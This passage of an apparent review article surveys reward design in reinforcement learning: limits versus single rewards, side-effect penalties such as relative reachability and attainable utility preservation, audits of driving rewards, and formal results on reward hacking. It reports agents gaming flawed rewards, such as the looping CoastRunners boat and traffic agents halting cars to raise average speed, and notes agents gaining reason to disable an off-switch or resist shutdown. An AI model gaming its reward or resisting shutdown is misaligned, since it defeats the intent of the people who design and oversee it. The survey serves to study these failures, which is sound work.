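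Ray and colleagues also address the objection that limits only move the problem from the reward to the cost function, which a designer can get wrong just as easily. They reply that methods for learning rewards from human data can learn costs too. They also conjecture that costs will transfer better between tasks, since a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building.

### Whether one reward can replace a limit

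Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that we can think of all goals as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Szepesvári argues that constrained MDPs count against it. For any reward on the same states and actions, some deterministic policy is optimal, but in a constrained MDP the best randomised policy may be better than every deterministic one. Merging reward and cost into one reward therefore does not reproduce the original problem, even with the optimal multiplier. He still thinks single-reward methods are useful, because an algorithm can use them to improve the policy while it adjusts the multiplier.

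Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a more general result for discounted rewards that depend only on the current state and action. They define a task as a ranking of all policies. If a task combines several rewards, a single reward can reproduce its ranking only if a weighted sum of the originals does. No weighted sum can reproduce the ranking for a task with a limit on one of its rewards, except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy meets the limit.

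The two-route example shows why. Within the limit, the designer prefers policies with more reward, so policies rank higher as p rises to 0.5. Above 0.5, policies break the limit and Skalse and Abate rank them by safety, so they rank lower as p rises further. But the expected value of any single reward for choosing a route has the form a + bp, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily or stay constant, but it cannot peak at 0.5.

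Skalse and Abate prefer a definition under which a reward must rank all policies correctly, because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the ranking of imperfect ones matters. They acknowledge that if a reward only has to rank the best policy first, a suitable reward exists for any deterministic policy that looks only at the current state. This weaker definition still does not help with the fair coin, which is a randomised policy.

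Another reply is to let the reward change. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that fixed (stationary) rewards cannot express a class of problems that includes constrained MDPs. An adaptive algorithm changes λ during training, so its penalised reward is not stationary.

A reward with memory can also solve the problem. If the robot earns a point whenever it takes a different route from the previous trip, it will alternate between the two routes, averaging 1.5 points under the original rewards with a failure rate of 0.1. But the designer has to know in advance that alternating is the solution.

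*Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, specifies the requirements that goals must satisfy for the reward hypothesis to hold, rather than accepting or rejecting it outright. According to Skalse and Abate, the paper builds on the standard axioms of expected utility. Those axioms imply that a coin toss between two options is never better than both, so a designer who would rather toss a fair coin between two routes than choose either one violates them.

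Skalse and Abate reach a similar conclusion about risk aversion. A cautious designer might prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists model such preferences by applying a concave function to the total, so that each additional point matters less. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if two rewards rank every conceivable run in the same order, one total must be a constant plus a positive multiple of the other. No second reward can therefore reproduce the exponential objective or the other usual risk-averse functions. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent has already earned, which a reward based only on the current state and action does not reflect.

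The theorem covers all sequences of states and actions, including those that cannot occur in a particular environment. Skalse and Abate concede that when the environment is shaped like a tree, so that each state can be reached by only one history, a designer can construct a reward whose total is any chosen transformation of the original total. This requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward would no longer produce the same behaviour in other environments.

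The same difficulty arises with instructions about what an agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". In any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies the same way this instruction does, but no single reward does so in every environment. To write a reward for a particular environment, the designer would have to work out in advance which states the agent can still return from.

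## Negative side effects

The delivery robot's reward depends only on parcels, steps and falls, so if knocking over a plant saves a step, the optimal policy knocks it over. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) explains that, in general, a reward that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to everything else in it, so an agent may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task. In the paper's example, a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room and breaks a vase of water in its path.

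The designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and the designer may not be able to list every possibility. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be harmful on average, because a room or building may already be the way people want it, and an arbitrary change disturbs that. Better training does not solve the problem. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) focuses on side effects that would occur even if the designer could compute the optimal policy for the stated reward.

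### A box in a corner

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents the problem as a small puzzle. An agent on a grid earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. A box blocks the direct path, and the agent can push it but not pull it. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box into a corner and can never move it again. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes the box sideways and can still push it back.

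The short path earns 45 points and the long one 43, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses the same grid. Leike and colleagues also score the agent on a hidden performance function, which represents what the designer actually wants. This function subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner, so the short path scores only 35 on it. Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on the whole suite of puzzles. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but did badly on the hidden score wherever the two differed. They expected this result because neither algorithm has a mechanism for handling such problems.

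A 3-point penalty for pushing the box into the corner can solve this puzzle, but the designer has to think about the box first. Research on side effects looks for a penalty that works without that foresight.

### Penalising change

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

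Here r is the task reward and s′ is a baseline, a state that represents how things would be without the agent's interference. After each action, the algorithm computes the baseline, measures the actual state's deviation d from it, and subtracts d times a weight β from the task reward. Unlike potential-based shaping, the penalty is meant to change which policy is optimal.

Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a ban because some tasks require irreversible changes. For example, an agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. With a suitable penalty weight β, the agent will still break eggs to make the omelette but won't walk through a vase to save a few seconds.

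In the box grid, β must be large enough that the extra penalty on the short path exceeds 2 points, or the agent will still take that path. It must also be small enough that the total penalty on the long path stays below 143 points, because the long path scores 43 before the penalty and an agent that goes nowhere for the full 100 steps scores −100. Many values satisfy both conditions if pushing the box into the corner counts as a clearly larger deviation than pushing it sideways, which depends on the baseline and the measure.

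### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, so every change since the agent began counts as a deviation, whoever caused it. Krakovna and colleagues call the resulting problem interference and illustrate it with a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the dish, nothing can restore the starting state, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt first.

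The inaction baseline is the state the environment would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for rescuing it. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. If the penalty is 1 point per step and 15 steps remain, the agent can avoid most of it by offsetting, which here means collecting the 50 points and then putting the vase back on the belt.

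*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to stop an agent from earning a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt, then putting it back to reduce its side-effect penalty. The baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at its latest step only. The agent is penalized once, when it lifts the vase and earns the reward. From then on, the baseline also contains an intact vase, so putting it back brings no benefit.

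The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling at the next step and will break whatever the agent does. To count the damage, the algorithm has to predict what happens if the agent drops the vase and what happens if it does not, assuming in both cases that the agent does nothing afterwards.

Even with these predictions, the agent may have no reason to prevent harm that it has set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. From then on, a broken vase is the expected outcome, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty.

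Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend returning to a baseline that starts at the beginning of the episode. According to Lindner and colleagues, Krakovna and colleagues would prevent offsetting, where the agent undoes its own work, by rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent this may also make the agent ignore side effects in those states. The reward also gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off, and some tasks are never complete. They conclude that designers need a new baseline that lets an agent close the door but not put the vase back on the belt.

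### Measuring the deviation

One way to measure deviation is by how hard it is to return to the baseline. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x, defined as the largest expected value of γᴺ under any policy, where N is the number of steps from x to y. If the agent can never reach y, R(x; y) is zero. The unreachability measure is 1 − R(s; s′), where s is the current state and s′ is the baseline state.

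This measure reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible action, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. It also fails in the box grid. If the agent pushes the box sideways and then back, the agent ends up on the other side of the box, so neither path lets it restore the exact starting state. Both paths incur the maximum penalty, and the agent chooses the shorter one.

Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead:

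d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The sum runs over all states x, and |S| is the number of states. The formula gives the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. Pushing the box into the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, so the agent incurs a larger penalty than for pushing it sideways.

A plain average over states can still underrate large amounts of damage. In an office with ten plants, where a fallen plant stays down, knocking over one plant makes half of the combinations of standing and fallen plants unreachable, so the deviation without discounting is 0.5. Knocking over all ten gives 0.999, only about twice as much. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, perhaps based on human feedback, but that requires someone to judge which states matter.

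Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces reachable states with achievable goals. The designer supplies auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which may be random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the optimal Q-value when the reward is Rᵢ, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − β · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The numerator is the total change in the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, and the denominator keeps the penalty on a similar scale across environments. Turner and colleagues reason that breaking a vase makes every goal that involves vases harder to achieve. A penalty based on random goals may therefore reflect the loss even if none of those goals resembles what the designer wants.

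Relative reachability penalises only losses, whereas AUP also penalises gains. Turner and colleagues included gains because of shutdown. If an agent would be switched off unless it acted, disabling its off-switch increases its ability to pursue almost any goal, and a measure that counts only losses imposes no penalty. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also discourage desirable changes.

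Krakovna and colleagues (2020) derive a similar measure from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else later. The agent earns extra reward for remaining able to reach a randomly chosen goal state. On its own, this reward encourages interference. For example, an agent might take food from someone who is eating because a later task could involve the food. They avoid this by giving no credit for future tasks that would have become impossible anyway. They prove that, in a deterministic environment, an agent with no current task then cannot do better than follow the baseline, and the incentives match those of relative reachability.

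### Results in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues (2018) compared side-effect penalties that used different combinations of baseline and measure, running Q-learning agents 20 times with each. They scaled the results so that 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the unsafe behaviour. In the box grid, agents with no penalty scored 0, as did agents with the unreachability penalty under every baseline. Agents with the relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored close to 1.

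In the other two grids, a badly designed penalty could be worse than none. Agents without a penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi grid and 0.98 in the vase grid. Relative reachability with the starting-state baseline lowered the sushi score to 0, and the discounted version with the inaction baseline lowered the vase score to 0. With the stepwise baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility did well in all three grids.

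These results show what each penalty can achieve with a well-chosen β. For each penalty and grid, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best hidden performance score. A designer who has not anticipated the side effect would not have this score, so they could not choose β this way.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grids, including versions of the box and vase puzzles and one with an off-switch. They used β = 0.67 and 30 random auxiliary rewards, though five were enough in the box grid. AUP agents with a perfect model of the environment behaved as desired in all five grids, compared with three for relative reachability and two for ordinary Q-learning. AUP agents that learned without a model failed only the off-switch test. Turner and colleagues attribute most of AUP's advantage over relative reachability to the stepwise baseline and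 to counting gains as well as losses. They expect relative reachability to pass all five tests with the same two design choices.

### Results in SafeLife

The researchers built one possible side effect into each level of the gridworlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) provides a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red cells. Green patterns do not affect its reward, but the side-effect score measures how far they end up from where they would have been without the agent. Wainwright and Eckersley warn that designers should never train on this score, since an agent that avoids only the effects on the test has not learned to avoid side effects in general.

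Agents trained with PPO received a penalty of β for each cell that differed from its starting state. In building tasks on static levels, raising β from 0 to 1 reduced damage to green patterns from 0.35 to 0.21 of the maximum, while task performance fell from 0.48 to 0.42. At β = 2, damage fell to 0.13 and performance to 0.27.

The penalty did much worse on levels that keep generating new yellow cells at random. In removal tasks, a β of 0.5 reduced green damage only from 0.28 to 0.23, but raised disturbance of the yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91. The agents were destroying new growth to return the grid towards its starting state, the same interference as in the sushi restaurant. When the task was only to reach the exit, a β of 0.1 cut the completion rate from 64 to 6.7 per cent without reducing the damage.

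*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested AUP in SafeLife. It used a single auxiliary reward, produced by a neural network that learned to compress the agent's observations into one number. The network trained on observations from random exploration, so it contained no information about which cells mattered. The table compares AUP with PPO without a penalty.

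| Task | Side effects relative to PPO | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Building, few green cells | 0.278 | Higher |
| Building, more green cells | 0.63 | Lower |
| Building, with random new cells | 0.39 | 11% higher |
| Removing red cells | About 0.75 | Similar |

AUP reduced side effects on all four tasks, usually without loss of reward. Agents penalized for changes from the starting state caused less damage than AUP agents on the second and fourth tasks, but they earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, they usually earned none.

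The size of the improvement is less certain. Turner and colleagues evaluated these agents on their training levels, and side effects tended to increase with the number of levels. In a separate set of runs on the first task, the same settings left just over half of PPO's side effects instead of 27.8%. Using more than two auxiliary rewards made the results worse, the opposite of what they had found in the small grids, and they could not explain why.

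### What the designer still has to choose

With an impact penalty, the designer doesn't have to list everything the agent might damage. In the SafeLife experiments, for example, nobody told the AUP agents to protect green cells. But adding the penalty changes the reward, and the designer can give the penalty the wrong baseline, impact measure or weight.

Doing nothing is a reasonable baseline for an office robot, but it would make a car on a winding road crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that, with this baseline, an agent driving the car would incur no penalty for spilling coffee inside it, since the coffee would spill in the crash anyway. A designer could use a cautious driving policy as the baseline, but would have to write a suitable policy for each kind of task. Recent work has not settled which baseline to use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate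 Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise inaction baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) uses a similar baseline, but as a reference value for judging how well an agent performs.

The measure causes problems when the size of a change does not reflect its harm. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose two reactions each earn 10 points, one releasing 1 kilogram of toxic waste and the other 3 kilograms of oxygen. With a penalty of β per kilogram, the toxic reaction is best for any positive β below 10, and shutting the plant is best above that. No positive β makes the harmless reaction optimal, whereas without the penalty the controller would be indifferent between the two reactions.

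A designer can fix this by choosing auxiliary rewards that distinguish toxic waste from oxygen, but must then still specify what is harmful. The method in the 2025 paper on altruism penalises only changes that its value functions score as negative. This allows beneficial side effects, but a version of AUP that counted only losses failed Turner and colleagues' off-switch test.

β is hard to choose, like any other penalty weight. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the useful range may be very narrow, so lowering β in fixed steps could skip it and turn an agent that does nothing into one that does damage. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight in AUP with one that an algorithm adjusts during operation, and gives formal guarantees on how often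 violations occur. It also allows any scoring function in place of the Q-values. The guarantees remove much of the guesswork about β, but their practical value depends on whether the scoring function detects the harms people care about.

Other recent work supplies information about harm directly. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) uses the box grid with a specification that refers to the cells around the box, so its designer has to know that the box matters. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, the agent has to work out from experience which actions are dangerous, both in the grids and in text scenarios such as a database migration. Whoever provides the danger signal has to recognise the harm but need not foresee it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) links side effects to software agents that call external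 tools. In its experiments, adding examples of what not to do worked no better than training on good examples alone.

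## Hidden errors in rewards written for one environment

A reward that penalises a harm can still make that harm the best choice if the environment differs from the one the designer had in mind. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal, and a crash loses it another 20 points and ends the run. In a test room with the goal 10 steps away, driving there loses 10 points and crashing on the first step loses 21, so the optimal policy is to drive to the goal. In a warehouse with the goal 50 steps away, driving there loses 50 points and crashing on the first step still loses 21, so the optimal policy is to crash immediately.

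The error could not show up in the test room, because crashing earns more reward than reaching the goal only when the goal is more than 21 steps away. Raising the crash penalty to 100 points fixes the error in the warehouse, but it returns in any building where the goal is more than 101 steps away. Adding a bonus for reaching the goal also raises the threshold but does not remove it.

The discount factor can also hide the error. With γ = 0.9, the step costs never add up to more than 10 points, however far away the goal is, so crashing is never worthwhile. If the designer later raises γ to 0.99 to make the robot plan further ahead, the 50-step drive loses 39.5 points and crashing at once becomes optimal.

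### The source for the charge of hidden bugs

Jansen and colleagues presumably had errors of this kind in mind when they warned that reward engineering can hide bugs. But the paper they cite, *Machine Learning* (Sculley, Davydov and colleagues, 2014), describes the maintenance costs that build up when a company runs machine-learning systems for years. Neither its abstract nor a detailed 2016 summary of it mentions reward functions or reinforcement learning. The abstract of a follow-up paper, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, refers to "prediction systems".

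One example in the summary does involve a hidden bug. After two teams merge, a company introduces new product numbers but leaves the old ones in its data, and the learning algorithm still relies on them. A year later, someone deletes the code that supplies the old numbers. The company's tests don't detect the change because no other system uses those numbers, and the algorithm's predictions go wrong.

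A reward, like the system in the product example, can depend on an undocumented feature of its surroundings. But the product system worked until somebody changed the data, while the robot's reward was wrong from the start and the short distance to the goal hid the error. The citation is therefore at most an analogy, and the evidence for the charge has to come from studies of rewards.

### A score designed for people

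The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game in which most players try to finish quickly. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect success in the race and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

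The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. Like the bicycle agent that rode in loops, it collected rewards meant for progress without making progress.

DeepMind (2020) attributes the result to a shaping reward that was not potential-based and so changed the optimal policy. But the reward was the game's built-in score, not something OpenAI had written to guide a learning agent. The score was probably a reasonable measure for people already trying to finish.

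OpenAI suggested several remedies, including learning from human demonstrations and inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games. It also noted that an inferred reward could fail. For example, an agent trained on racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road matters little even where the stakes are higher.

### An audit of driving rewards

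A single example like the boat shows little about how common such errors are. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) looked for them in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, most of them from leading conferences and journals, and examined ten in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run, so they got the missing details by writing to the researchers.

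Their simplest test compares two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the second. The two trips could be scored, without discounting, under nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher score. This can easily happen when a car earns reward for progress. If a full trip earns 100 points and a collision loses 20, a car that crashes halfway finishes with 30 points and a parked car finishes with 0.

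A second test finds how often a car could crash before the reward would favour leaving it parked. Suppose a 10-kilometre trip earns 10 points if the car arrives and loses 1,000 if it crashes halfway, while staying parked earns nothing. Driving and parking then have equal value if the car completes 100 trips for every crash, which is one crash per 1,005 kilometres. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would favour driving a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate. One of the nine came from a project presented as a racing game, which they say should not be held to this standard.

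The final reward for driving should reflect how much risk people accept, even if a designer worries that a large collision penalty would teach an untrained agent to stay parked. Knox and colleagues point out that training can start from a better policy, or with a small penalty that rises to its proper value as the driving improves.

They also found that at least 13 of the 19 publications rewarded rules of thumb about good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane. One penalised changing lanes, which may encourage steady driving on a quiet road but also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Eight of the ten rewards studied in detail contained such terms, and none of those eight papers explicitly separated them from the true reward.

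The audit examined only the reward functions, so it does not show that the trained cars were dangerous. A reward function that scores a crash halfway through a trip above staying parked may still score a completed trip above both, and a car that can complete its trips will then learn to do so. The error matters when the car is unlikely to arrive and should stay parked, for example in a severe storm. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the context of Autonomous Driving* (2024) still found that researchers gave too little attention to reward design. It notes that the right reward depends on the region, the weather and whether the car is in a city.

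### Thirty experts and a small grid

Some of these errors might reflect the difficulty of driving. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave experts a much easier task. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The goal is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger.

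The designer sets four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A correct reward is easy to write. It gives the agent 1 point whenever it is not hungry and 0 otherwise. The 30 participants, most of them doctoral students, had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings. The food and water could move to different corners each time a participant trained an agent, and the reward had to work for every layout. The ten best submissions earned a $10 bonus.

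When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the submitted rewards had an optimal policy that did as well as the correct one. With the food and water as far apart as possible, the figure was 47 per cent. One participant's reward gave 0.5 points per step for being hungry but not thirsty, 1 point for being neither, and −0.05 for being both. It was valid for adjacent corners, but in the hardest layout its optimal policy was to stay hungry and keep drinking.

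The difference comes from distance. On the smaller of the study's two grids, the food and water are 3 steps apart in the easiest layout and 9 in the hardest. An agent walking from the water to the food becomes thirsty before it arrives 27 per cent of the time in the easiest layout and 61 per cent in the hardest. When the journey usually fails, the agent earns more by staying at the water for a steady half point. As with the robot that crashes, the reward is correct only for short distances.

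Most participants ranked the four conditions from worst to best and gave each a suitable number. Booth and colleagues identify this as the main cause of the invalid rewards, because a learning algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over time, and an agent can repeatedly collect a modest reward for a tolerable condition. Only 30 per cent of the experts mentioned this. Of the 30 participants, 29 added some kind of shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the simple correct reward.

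The experts also fitted their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward each person had tried, using three standard algorithms. Twenty-two people had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout. Of these, 15 had tried but not submitted another reward that did much better with at least one of the algorithms. One of the 15 rejected a reward that scored 138,092 over training with the DDQN algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031.

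Experiments without people gave the same result. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger during training. The rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical order. Changing the learning rate had a similar effect.

An invalid reward has the wrong optimal policy, so better learning cannot help, whereas a reward that suits only one algorithm may have the right optimal policy and still be hard to learn from. The study covers one artificial task and a one-hour session, and experts with more time might have corrected more of their mistakes. But this task had a known correct answer to check against, which real tasks rarely have.

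### More capable learners

A reward may also work for one agent and fail for a more capable one in the same environment. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using simulators of four tasks: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin treatment for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. For each simulator they wrote a true reward and at least one flawed substitute, or proxy, with nine proxies in all. They trained agents with neural networks of very different sizes on the proxies, then measured the agents' true reward.

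| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
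| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Yes | No |

In one traffic task, the agent controls cars joining a motorway from a slip road, and the proxy reward is the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but the stopped cars made the average commute longer.

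Pan and colleagues call this kind of sudden change a phase transition. It means that testing smaller networks does little to predict how a larger one will behave. Hacking also occurred even though the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most of the tasks, including in runs produced by the trained agents.

The researchers chose the flaws deliberately, so five failures in nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary designers fail. Some of the true rewards are also debatable. In the diabetes task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. They count as failures only because the true reward is the cost to a patient who cannot afford the extra insulin. In Riverraid, when the proxy penalised shooting, larger networks did better on both the proxy and the true reward because they flew more skilfully and survived longer.

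### Which proxies are safe to optimise

Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated reward while doing badly by the designer's intended goal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this into a formal definition. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected discounted rewards of a policy π under two reward functions. The two are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

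J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if switching from one policy to another can increase the proxy reward while decreasing the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and improving the proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy reward that gives 1 point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two, while the owner prefers the reverse. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is still incomplete, because it omits the kitchen, but it is unhackable because it never reverses the owner's preference between two sets of rooms.

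That holds only while the robot follows a fixed plan. If it can also clean each room with some probability, the proxy can rank a worse policy above a better one. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans each of the other rooms half the time, earns 1 point on the proxy and 2 from the owner. A robot that never cleans the kitchen, but cleans each of the other rooms 60 per cent of the time, earns 1.2 on the proxy and 1.2 from the owner.

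Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment of the type they consider, which has finitely many states and actions and fixed rewards that depend on them. If the set of policies includes all randomised policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The paper's abstract omits the first exception, which covers potential-based shaping, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) includes it when restating the theorem.

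The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two rewards weight these frequencies in genuinely different ways, some small shift in the frequencies raises the value under one reward and lowers it under the other. If all randomised policies are allowed, one of them produces that shift.

The theorem therefore means that no proxy that leaves something out or blurs a distinction is safe to improve by every route. It does not establish whether a learning algorithm will encounter a harmful pair of policies, or how much harm the change would do. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative. They also prove that unhackable proxies exist for finite sets of policies, such as all deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a detail in that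 second theorem, which requires that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. The 2026 paper also extends the theory to agents that train in an imperfect model of their environment. It finds a similar impossibility, but no matching guarantee for finite sets.

### Rewards written by language models

Much recent work uses language models to write rewards. *ROOT* (2026), which looks for rewards that produce behaviour a user has specified, cites several such methods. REvolve improves a population of rewards using human feedback, R\* evolves the structure of a reward and tunes its parameters, and RF-Agent searches a tree of candidate rewards. Auto MC-Reward writes rewards for Minecraft.

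These methods automate trial and error, so the results of Booth and colleagues are relevant to them. Both *ROOT* and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) cite that study. If a program tries hundreds of rewards in one simulator with one learning algorithm and keeps the highest scorer, it may select a reward that suits only that combination. Booth and colleagues raise a similar concern about earlier automated methods, which usually choose the reward first and then adjust everything else to suit it. They suggest that choosing the reward and the other components together might work better.

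Automation could also help, because a program can test each candidate reward in many layouts and with several algorithms, which a person cannot do in an hour. Whether a language model's rewards are safer than a person's therefore probably depends as much on the range of tests as on how well the rewards are written.

Language models can also exploit the rewards they are trained on. In a 2020 experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, which Pan and colleagues cite, a model learned to summarise text using a reward learned from human judgements. When training optimised this reward too far, people rated the summaries as worse, so the reward still differed from what people wanted even though it had been learned from them.

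### What testing and revision can catch

Designers can test, audit and change a reward, and some evidence suggests that this removes the worst errors. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the behaviour of the trained cars. They think trial and error had probably caught them, since all eight publications that described their design process reported using it. Their audit also shows that a designer can learn a lot about a reward without training anything. Comparing a crash with a parked car takes a few lines of arithmetic, and the same comparison would expose the error in the robot's reward if someone thought to try a goal 50 steps away.

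It can be hard to identify the environments that will reveal a mistake in a reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) tested a method that picks the environments most likely to do so for a driving reward. The method led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or by a rule of thumb for difficulty. In one revealing case, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles. The experiment used simulated designers, so the results do not show how well people would correct the mistakes the method reveals.

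In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) assume that the designer will miss some cases. Their agent treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the training environment. It infers which true rewards could explain why the designer wrote that reward, then acts cautiously in new environments where those possible rewards differ. Booth and colleagues regard their results as support for this approach because many of their experts wrote rewards that were valid in some layouts and invalid in others.

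Repeated testing also has a drawback, because each time a designer adjusts the reward after watching an agent, the reward becomes better suited to that agent and environment. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then train the final agent for longer than any agent they tested. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. A designer who stopped testing early would have seen only the improvement. Knox and colleagues recommend revising the true reward only to measure the outcome better, and keeping separate any terms that merely speed up learning.

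Monitoring the trained agent is a further safeguard, but early results were uneven. Pan and colleagues tested simple detectors meant to flag policies whose behaviour differed suspiciously from that of a trusted policy. The best scores were close to 89 per cent, where guessing would score 50 per cent. But each of the three detectors they report scored below 60 per cent on at least one of five tasks, and one scored 45 per cent on the COVID task.

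More recent papers propose ways to measure and repair rewards. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) scores a reward by how well its ranking of behaviour agrees with a person's, and warns that the score may mislead if the person's stated preferences do not reflect what they believe. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a weaker definition of hacking from Laidlaw and colleagues, in which a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable only if its optimal policy does worse than a chosen reference policy. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the repaired reward is not hackable in this sense. This guarantee may be useful to a designer who has an acceptable reference policy, but it still permits policies that improve the proxy at the expense of the true reward, as long as the proxy's optimal policy does at least as well as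 the reference.

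## Temporal-logic constraints and the automata that track them

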